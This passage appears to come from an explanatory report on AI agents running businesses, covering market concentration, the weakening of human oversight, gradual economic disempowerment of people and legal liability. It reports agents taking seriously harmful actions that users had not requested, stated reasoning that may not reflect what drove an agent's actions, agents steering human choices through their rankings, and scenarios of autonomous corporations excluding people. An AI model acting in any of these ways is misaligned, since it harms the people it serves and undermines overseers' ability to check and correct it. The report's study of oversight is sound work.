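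Smaller start-ups do not show that this is happening, though. If the number of start-ups stays the same and each employs fewer people, fewer people have a say in what the firms do. A new firm also needs customers, and finding them was the hardest part for the agents in Andon Labs' three-day trial. Being able to start a firm cheaply may help people who already have a reputation or an unusual product more than it helps people selling what many others already sell.

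Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, could limit the power of suppliers. If a free model can run the lamp shop for $300 a month in computing costs, no supplier can charge much more for an equally good agent, and none can cut the shop off from AI. Carvalho expects the risk of concentration to shrink but not disappear if advanced AI becomes cheap, which seemed more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model for $5.58 million. The profits might go to companies that build popular services on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the makers of network equipment did. Those companies could expand quickly because they would need few new employees.

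Open-weight models can protect a business from its AI supplier, though it still needs chips to run them. Users can also train these models to stop refusing requests, so a dishonest owner could build an AI accountant that hides debts. Policies that spread power among firms can therefore weaken checks within each firm.

Widely held shares would spread the profits of a giant firm but give each owner little influence over its decisions. If ten million people owned equal parts of a company that earned $100 billion a year, each person's part would earn $10,000 and carry one ten-millionth of the votes. Few owners would have the time or knowledge to challenge the directors. Large pension funds can vote on behalf of many savers, but then the funds' managers, or the software that advises them, make the decisions. Share ownership could also become less equal if people who lose their wages have to sell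 their shares.

Competition law can block mergers, punish cartels and stop a dominant company from abusing its position. It does much less against a firm that grows simply by charging less, since the law is usually meant to encourage low prices. Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical tool, but he expects governments to be tempted to protect their leading AI companies for national security reasons.

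Rules meant to control agents could also unintentionally make firms larger. Coase noted that a sales tax falls on transactions between firms but not on the same transactions inside one, which gives firms a reason to merge. A law that required a person to approve every contract between two companies' agents would have a similar effect. The lamp shop and its manufacturer could avoid the approvals by merging, which would leave fewer independent owners and fewer decisions that a person reviews.

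## How oversight weakens while people remain formally in charge

A person can review a decision and still have little say in it. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to find a packaging supplier. The agent looks at 200 companies, rejects 195, ranks the other five and writes a paragraph about each. The manager reads the paragraphs and signs a contract with the top-ranked company. She has the authority to make or overturn the decision, but the agent has most of the influence over what she chooses. It may have rejected every company that needs more than two weeks to deliver, although she would have waited three weeks for a lower price. She can change the ranking, but she doesn't know about the cheaper suppliers the agent left out.

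### Why a sensible manager approves what she has not checked

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate suggests a project, and the manager chooses how much effort to spend learning about the possible projects herself. If she learns enough, she picks the one she likes best. Otherwise she approves the suggestion, because choosing another project without enough information would probably be worse.

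How much a manager loses by relying on an agent depends on how closely its aims match hers. Suppose the best supplier would save the firm $10,000, and the manager knows enough to choose it herself in one case out of ten. In the other nine, she accepts the agent's recommendation. If the supplier it recommends would save 95% as much as the best one, the firm saves $9,550 on average. If that supplier would save only half as much, the average falls to $5,500. The agent effectively makes nine decisions out of ten either way, so a firm can lose control of its purchasing while its accounts still look healthy.

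*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's idea about human subordinates to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI recommendations can steer people who make the final choice. For each of several jobs, 528 participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with balanced recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The candidates were similarly qualified, so following the AI did not seem to mean choosing a worse one, and people might resist more if it recommended somebody clearly worse. But employers often have to choose between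 similar candidates, and a bias that affects only those choices can still exclude many people.

Workplace rules can add to the AI's influence. The World Economic Forum warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers have to justify every decision that departs from a recommendation. For example, a recruiter has a reason to accept the AI's candidate if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written page.

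### Too many decisions

Suppose a retailer's agent takes 5,000 actions a day, such as refunds, price changes and stock orders, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer could check 240 of them, or 4.8%. Checking them all would take about 21 reviewers.

If AI agents take 5,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, they make five serious errors a day. A reviewer who checks 240 of those actions a day at random, and recognizes every error among them, finds about one serious error every four days. About 20 others go unnoticed in that time.

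Real reviewers also miss errors in work they check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, yet participants fixed only 28 of these 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

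| Reviewers | Share of actions checked | Serious errors found per day, perfect reviewers | Serious errors found per day, reviewers who catch 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 24% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 48% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 21 | 100% | 5 | 2 |

Two minutes may also be too little time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A programming task takes longer than a refund, but a supplier contract could easily take longer still.

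Asking a person to approve more actions can make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource, some of which is used by each approval request. The Claude Code testers' catch rate, for example, fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 requests. Suppose one filter shows a reviewer 40 actions a day, including 90% of the dangerous ones, while a more cautious filter shows her 400, including 99%. At the testers' rates, she would stop about 15% of all dangerous actions with the first filter and about 6% with the second.

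Many people respond to constant approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals off.

Agents that look equally good can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. If the same percentages applied to the retailer's 5,000 daily actions, the first system would need two more full-time reviewers than the second.

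### Decisions that outrun the reviewer

An agent that works around the clock and takes 5,000 actions a day acts about once every 17 seconds. While a reviewer spends two minutes on one action, the agent takes about seven more, and some of them may build on the one being reviewed.

Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if none of them are working when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose that at six on a Friday evening, an AI agent starts spending $40 an hour advertising a product that has sold out. By nine on Monday morning it has wasted $2,520, even though the marketing manager had the authority to stop it at any time.

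Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. Their example is company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives and usually have to approve it because they have no time to investigate. A manager who sees an agent's contract an hour before the supplier's offer expires is in a similar position.

Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. Time pressure left that rate unchanged but made their final estimates less accurate. Because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including many in which the AI was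 right, the share of wrong suggestions that misled an expert must have been higher.

### Reasons that are hard to follow

Suppose the retailer's agent drops a supplier the firm has used for ten years. The owner asks why and gets a record of 300 steps, including web searches, emails, calculations and the agent's comments. At one step, the agent assumed that a cheaper rival's price included delivery. Reading the whole record would take her an afternoon for this one decision, and the summary she could read instead leaves out the assumption.

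Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this problem with an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, each action and screenshots. In one task, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was watching and could intervene. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

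The researchers then designed a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve other people judged answers using both the old and new displays. Their accuracy barely changed, from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one. They spotted wrong answers faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study is too small to measure these effects precisely, but it suggests that a better display could make a firm's managers more confident in their judgments without making them much more accurate.

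Across the three studies, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process can still contain a bad step, so this is a poor way to judge an answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. If so, reading the explanation carefully would not be enough, and the owner would have to check the supplier's price list herself.

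### Losing the skill to judge

A bank's credit officer reviews 1,000 loan applications a year, each with a recommendation from an agent. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time gives her 50 mistakes a year to learn from, while one that is wrong 0.2% of the time gives her two, and she may not recognise either. The more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when the concern was industrial machinery.

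Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI agents weakens the abilities reviewers need. They also see a possible feedback loop, because developers often train models on people's reactions, and careless approvals could lead later models to treat poor work as acceptable.

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Experience with AI agents had no noticeable effect. A firm that replaces people who know lending with people who know AI tools may therefore weaken its review of loans.

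Expertise doesn't give full protection, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

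Experiments like these may exaggerate how readily people defer to AI at work. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, which included all four studies that found no bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

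This is reassuring for a bank whose credit officers answer for bad loans and have time to investigate them, but less so for a firm that pays reviewers by the number of files they clear. Online workers did badly under those conditions.

### Responsibility that nobody takes up

Suppose the retailer's agent starts charging some customers twice for delivery. The finance team assumes the sales team checks charges. The sales team assumes IT tested the agent, IT relies on the company that supplied it, and the supplier's contract leaves testing to the retailer. Each assumption is reasonable, and several people could stop the overcharging if they looked.

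Departments that share the cost of a fault may each have little reason to look for it. Suppose a fault costs a retailer $10,000, split equally among five departments, and finding it would take $3,000 worth of one department's time. The department that looked for it would spend $3,000 to save itself $2,000. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point about several superiors who share the benefit of intervening. The superiors' control weakens further if they all have to agree before any of them can act.

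Adding a reviewer can fail for the same reason. Two people who each independently catch 60% of errors together catch 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, which is less than the 60% one careful person would catch alone.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that most of the burden of oversight falls on users. Companies tell users to review an agent's claims and double-check its work, but rarely give them the means to do so. Users are often also trying to get their own jobs done with the agent, so time spent checking delays the work their employers measure.

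### What the largest companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether big companies publicly acknowledge such problems. They collected 539 documents, including annual reports and AI policies, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. A language model searched the documents for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, and people checked its classifications. One risk was loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI systems and letting AI diminish human control.

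Of the 100 largest companies, 4% acknowledged this risk, compared with 41% for discrimination. All four were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the companies sampled from the next 900 mentioned it, so the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.4%, with a plausible range up to 3.1%. In a separate survey, AI risk experts rated how responsible companies that deploy AI are for addressing the loss of human agency, and gave them 4.2 out of 5.

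A company can manage a risk without writing about it, and 71 of the 100 largest reported at least some action on AI risks in general. The study also leaves out unlisted AI developers such as OpenAI. But the lack of disclosure is hard to reconcile with the EY survey, in which 41% of leaders said their agents could make or approve material decisions. Investors and regulators who rely on public documents would rarely learn that a company had delegated such decisions, let alone how well anyone reviewed them.

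### How firms could keep control with fewer checks

One great advantage of agents over employees is that software can record everything an agent does. Nobody has a complete record of a human buyer's phone calls and lunches with suppliers. Chan and colleagues propose activity logs, real-time monitoring and identifiers that show which agent took part in a transaction. A firm can also rerun an agent's decision with one detail changed. If it suspects bias in a hiring agent, it can swap the names on 1,000 résumés and see whether the shortlist changes, a test that would be impractical with a human recruiter. However, logs are useful only if somebody examines them, as Bottleneck Labs found with its agents' unwanted invoices.

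Software can do much of the reviewing of agents' actions. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions, and in 2.4% of those with an automated check. Users chose which kind of session to run, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

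Anthropic's check caught 89% of dangerous commands. If a similar check caught the same share of the retailer's five serious errors a day and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, a person would have about 54 actions a day to review, which would take less than two hours. A real check might catch fewer errors, because commercial mistakes are often less obvious than a command that deletes a database. It also works only if the person reads the flagged actions and doesn't just clear them.

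Random sampling is enough for many errors that a firm can undo. A reviewer who checks 240 actions a day will miss most individual mistakes, but she can notice when serious errors become more common. If their share jumps from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that she sees at least one on the first day rises from about 21% to 91%, assuming she recognizes every serious error she checks. Once she understands the cause, the retailer can search the logs for similar cases and refund every affected customer.

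That approach fails when an agent pays a fraudster or deletes a firm's only customer records. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) suggests delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones. If only 100 of the retailer's 5,000 daily actions are hard to undo, one reviewer can spend almost five minutes on each.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have learned when to pay attention, though frequent interruptions don't prove that they interrupt at the right moments.

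Reviewers may also need reminders that agents fail. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, a firm could keep reviewers alert by regularly planting harmless errors and telling them which ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and giving them work that preserves their skills.

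None of these measures would show the purchasing manager the 195 suppliers that her agent rejected. She could ask to see ten of them, chosen at random, along with the five on her list. If a tenth of the rejected suppliers would have suited her better than the winner, she would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one and learning that the agent is looking for the wrong thing.

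## Whether an economy could stop depending on people

Even if nobody checks what a firm's agents do, the firm still has to sell something, and today most of what firms sell eventually reaches people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to workers as pay. Kulveit and colleagues argue that modern economies provide for people fairly well largely because firms depend on them as workers and customers. If AI took over most of the work and many spending decisions, firms could gradually stop providing what people want, even if no AI system set out to harm anyone.

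In their example, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and she can pay because she earns money doing something else. If machines did all of this work, including hers, firms could still make coffee, but she would need another source of income to buy it.

### Explicit and implicit influence

People exert explicit influence when they try to steer the economy or the state, for example by boycotting a company, going on strike, buying from a firm whose conduct they approve of, or voting for a law. They also have implicit influence, without trying, because they are needed. A mining company may pay for a clinic in a remote town because it loses output when miners are ill. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed.

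Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more than explicit influence and is easier to overlook, because nobody has seen an economy without it. Explicit influence also partly depends on implicit influence. Suppose a warehouse strike stops $1 million worth of deliveries a day. If robots later do 95% of the work, the same strike might stop only $50,000 worth, so the company could hold out much longer before offering anything.

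The power of votes depends less directly on the need for people's work. If machines could do the jobs of officials and soldiers, a government that ignored an election would have less to fear from their refusal to obey.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means people's share of economic influence shrinks while they stay well off. Absolute disempowerment means they can no longer get what they need. The table shows how both could happen to people who live on their wages, assuming their necessities always cost 40 units.

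| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 6% | 3% |
| Income from work | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Income left after necessities | 20 | 20 | −10 |

In the middle column, workers can buy exactly what they buy today, but their share of the economy has fallen to a tenth of its current level. Firms that once earned most of their money from workers now earn most of it from other buyers. In the last column, workers' income has halved and no longer covers necessities, although the economy produces ten times as much as before.

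Prices matter as much as wages. If necessities rose from 40 to 70, workers in the middle column could not afford them either. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. AI firms could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers could stop maintaining the infrastructure for goods that few buyers can still pay for. Entertainment might still be almost free, because it needs little besides computing power.

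But the labour share doesn't measure all of people's influence. If the workers in the table also owned the machines, they would receive the other 94% of income and have more to spend than ever. Whether a falling labour share disempowers people therefore depends on who owns the rest and whether the owners can still decide how to use it.

### Firms that trade mainly with each other

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an earlier version of this risk. In its scenario, people set up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Other autonomous corporations later take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and sell raw materials to the first ones. If some combination of these corporations could maintain and expand itself without people, people would have nothing to offer that the corporations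 needed.

Suppose a town and a chip factory both want the water from a river. The town's residents can pay $5 million a year for it, and the factory can pay $50 million. If the factory also needs the residents as workers, its managers have a reason to leave them enough to drink. If it doesn't, only the law or somebody's goodwill protects the town. Critch and Krueger worry about this on a much larger scale, where most people would be unable to bid even for the survival of their species.

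No single company would have to intend this result or be responsible for it. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, so the machine economy could endanger them just by using resources and producing waste. Critch and Krueger present this as something to prevent, not as a prediction.

### Who would buy the goods

An obvious objection is that firms can't profit from goods nobody can afford. The economist Larry Kotlikoff raises this problem (Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*). A sudden loss of wages could indeed cause a slump, as in the Citrini scenario. Over the longer run, though, wages are only one source of demand. If output is 1,000 and wages are 60, spending might look like this:

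| Buyer | Spending | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | Food, housing, coffee |
| Owners of machines and land | 150 | Houses, travel, medical care |
| Governments, from taxes on owners | 240 | Pensions, hospitals, weapons |
| Firms | 550 | Power stations, chips, data centres |

All 1,000 units are sold, but workers buy only 6% of them. Owners, governments and firms buy the rest, with very different consequences for people. Owners buy what they want for themselves, which may include little that poorer people need. Governments could spend their 240 on benefits for everyone or on automated armies. Firms buy energy and computing power to produce more, which helps people only if somebody eventually uses the extra output for them.

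*The benevolence of the butcher* describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the advanced AI and robots. They could trade among themselves and leave everyone else out. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. Owners who needed neither workers nor mass-market customers would have no self-interested reason to supply everyone else, who would then depend on the owners' benevolence.

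In principle, an economy could even do without wealthy consumers. Suppose power stations need 40 machines to produce 100 units of energy, and a factory needs 80 units of energy to make 50 machines. That leaves a surplus of 20 units of energy and 10 machines. If the firms use the whole surplus to expand, both can grow by 25% a year without selling anything to a person.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, makes this point with a model that treats people and machines alike. Both supply labour and use resources to maintain themselves and increase their numbers. At one extreme, machines produce only for other machines, and the economy still works. Korinek therefore calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

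*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) concludes instead that the profit rate falls to zero as human work disappears. It assumes that only human work creates new value, which is the source of profit, and that machines only pass on the value already in them. But most economists reject this theory of value, and the power stations and the factory in the example have a physical surplus to reinvest whether or not anyone worked there.

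### Whether production for nobody could last

It is harder to explain why anyone would let such an economy continue. Somebody has to keep reinvesting the surplus, but human owners would normally want to spend some of it. For example, a pension fund that owned the power stations would ask for dividends, and its members would spend them on food and housing, so production would again serve human wants.

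Competition could weaken this link. If one firm reinvests everything and grows by 25% a year, while a similar firm pays dividends and grows by 15%, the first will be about five times as large as the second after 20 years. Its shareholders may accept going without dividends because their shares are worth more, but if they never take any money out, the firm's growth only increases their wealth on paper. Korinek sees a hint of this in large technology companies that accumulate wealth while their shareholders have little control.

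A more direct route would be to let AI systems own property. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which robots become legal persons in 2030, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and share prices stop reflecting human prosperity. The robots gain the right to keep and spend money before people lose their economic importance, so lawmakers have a clear point at which to intervene.

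Automation also needs investment, some of which comes from workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation no longer needs those savings, a point they call "automation breakaway". Suppose continued automation needs 200 units of investment a year, workers save 10% of their income, and owners of capital and AI save 30%. If each group earns 500, workers save 50 and owners save 150, so automation still needs the workers' savings. Once owners earn about 667, their savings alone cover the 200 units.

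Before breakaway, automation that cuts wages quickly may also leave the next round of automation short of funding, because workers save less. But automation can bring breakaway closer even if it reduces output, because owners' income can still rise. If output falls from 1,000 to 980 while owners' income rises from 600 to 700, owners who save 30% of their income will save 210 instead of 180. Edhan and Hellman also find that investors, expecting wages to fall, may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

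In the model, workers' total income can rise or fall after breakaway, depending on how easily AI replaces them. Average pay in the remaining jobs can rise even as the number of jobs shrinks. Either way, workers would have lost one form of implicit influence, since nobody would need their savings.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

Growth economists have studied what would happen to wages in such an economy. Their answers depend mainly on what remains scarce.

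Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, first consider machines that are perfect substitutes for human workers. Adding machine workers lowers wages at first, because more workers share the same buildings and equipment. If firms can add buildings and equipment at the same pace, each worker eventually has as much to work with as before, and wages return to their earlier level. Human workers' share of income still falls towards zero as machine workers multiply. This is relative disempowerment for anyone who lives on wages.

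*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for an economy in which computing power can do any kind of work and keeps growing. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work and live theatre supplementary. Computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

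Output in the model then grows in proportion to

computing power + the computing power needed to replace all human workers

If human work is worth 60 units of computing power and computers supply another 40, output is 100 and the labour share is 60%. If computers supply 940, output rises to 1,000 and the labour share falls to 6%. Wages stay above zero because each worker still saves computing power that can be used elsewhere, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work by computer. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, whereas in this future "we would not be missed". People could therefore be better paid than today and still have lost their implicit influence.

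Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. Restrepo assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI firms might be able to pay far more for both.

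Korinek's simplest model shows how much this matters. With an illustrative 30% of income going to land and energy, output is proportional to

(land and energy)^0.3 × (human labour + machine labour)^0.7

The supply of land and energy is fixed, and so is the number of human workers.

| Total labour, human and machine | Output | Human wages | Income from land and energy | Wages plus land and energy |
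|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (people only) | 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 501 | 35 | 150 | 185 |
| 100 | 2,512 | 18 | 754 | 771 |

When machines increase the supply of labour tenfold, output rises fivefold and wages halve. People who own land gain far more than workers lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a tax on land could compensate workers without reducing the amount of land. Restrepo notes that the combined income from wages and land would rise. A worker benefits from this rise only if she owns land or receives part of the tax revenue.

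Land and energy may not be as fixed as the model assumes. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and AI could help capture more. Housing near a city centre is harder to expand, so even workers whose wages held steady might have to live farther away.

### What comparative advantage can promise

Some economists expect trade to protect human workers even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a computer can produce ten contracts or two garden designs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. Each garden design takes the place of one contract for the person and five for the computer, so the person has a comparative advantage in garden design. She and the computer's owner both gain if she designs gardens, the computer writes contracts, and they trade.

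But a computer can also design a garden for 50 cents, so she can't charge much more than that for an hour's work. In AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek says comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that people can live on what they earn from it. If data centres also drive up the price of land and energy, her 50 cents will buy even less.

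There are stronger reasons to think some human work would stay valuable. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that people watch sport partly because the athletes are human, so no amount of computing power would replace them. They also cite research which found that, for visual tasks AI can already do, people would often remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

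*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a limit on computing power. If replacing people in an essential physical job would take 1,000 units of computing power and the world can never supply more than 800, people will keep doing part of that job. They would also keep some implicit influence, because growth would depend on them. That protection would be strongest for jobs such as repair work in unpredictable places, and it would disappear if better robots or software brought the requirement below 800.

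Thompson and colleagues are also less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy without AI, but today's workers would start from one that is already partly automated. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

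Rising pay in the next few years would be good for workers, but it wouldn't rule out the long-run risk. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path on which wages rise for years, because people become more valuable in the tasks machines can't yet do, then collapse shortly before full automation. In Restrepo's model, pay changes gradually if computing power limits automation, but can drop suddenly if new software is the limit.

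### Ownership, taxes and loyal agents

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument can point out that people own the machines. In the example with an output of 1,000, owners receive 940, and machines have no legal claim to any of it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich by owning capital, but doubt that ownership would keep them in control if AI made decisions too fast and complex for people to follow. Their doubt applies more to a saver with a few shares than to a founder who can replace the board. People without capital would be in a worse position than people with it, so most people might lose influence long before humanity as a whole does.

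Korinek and Stiglitz discuss keeping some land and energy under human ownership by giving people permanent rights to them and banning the sale of those rights to AI systems. Without the ban, people might sell for a good price and later be unable to afford to buy back what they needed. The arrangement could secure people's basic needs, but Korinek and Stiglitz describe it as a kind of human "reservation", and AI would still be dominant outside it.

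States can also redistribute income. A 10% tax on the owners' 940 would raise 94, more than all wages combined, so a rich automated economy could easily afford to support everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because the government would depend less on workers for taxes while citizens would depend on it for income. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax, as tobacco companies did against health rules.

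They compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway also has large oil revenues but remains a democracy, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that the order of events matters, which supports early action but not the claim that decline is inevitable.

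Another objection is that well-aligned agents would act for their principals, so if a billion people each had a loyal agent, those agents could warn them about losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system is not enough, because every agent can do what its principal asks while the overall result gets worse. For example, a factory owner's loyal agent may correctly advise her to replace her staff, because she will go bankrupt if her competitors do it first. She might prefer that nobody did it, but her agent can't arrange that alone. Loyal agents could still make an agreement between competitors easier to negotiate and monitor, which may reduce the problem even if it doesn't solve it.

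The debate reached a wider public in 2026. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026) cites a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is open to doubt, because building data centres and robots takes political support as well as money, and people losing their income might vote to stop it while they still had influence.

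*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether people could in practice take back what they had delegated to AI, and that trained staff, independent backup systems and tested procedures for switching over would make that easier. These measures would cost money every year, so a firm that paid for them voluntarily could lose business to one that didn't.

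## Who answers for a business run by agents

A law can make every competitor bear such costs. The law also slows the removal of people in a more basic way, because business depends on having somebody to hold to account. A manufacturer wants to know whom it can sue if the lamp shop doesn't pay. A bank has to verify who its customer is, and the US tax authority asks a new company to name an individual responsible for it. An agent can fill in the forms, but it can't be the bank's customer or the responsible individual.

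No one can sue an agent. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that the law treats robots as property. It treats software the same way, so a victim of either has to find a person or company to sue.

### Contracts, harm and directors' duties

Suppose the lamp shop's agent emails an order for 5,000 lamps at $11 each, although the owner had told it never to spend more than $6,000. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, argues that a company authorises the contracts its algorithm makes, or ratifies them by approving them afterwards. On this view the shop may owe $55,000, even if nobody can explain why the agent ordered so many.

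The private $6,000 limit may not help the shop. A human buyer who seems to have authority can bind a firm, whatever the firm told the buyer in private. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the other side often can't observe such instructions. Courts sometimes release a firm from a contract if the other side knew the order was a mistake, but a manufacturer might reasonably believe that a shop wanted 5,000 lamps.

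When an automated system causes harm, courts look to the company that uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning would fit an agent that invents a refund policy.

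The customer won because the airline had been careless. If an owner takes every reasonable precaution and her agent still harms a stranger, the stranger may get no compensation under a rule based on carelessness.

In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, the board must manage the business or direct its management, and each director must be a human being. The board can delegate much of the work, so an agent could choose suppliers and set prices but could not be a director. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware courts have also expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. A board that received no reports on its purchasing agent would be taking a legal risk, but a monthly summary, perhaps written by another agent, might be enough to protect it even if the directors still understood little about the agent's decisions.

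Some legislators want to remove doubt about who is responsible. Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

### Oversight duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Firms that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skill and authority.

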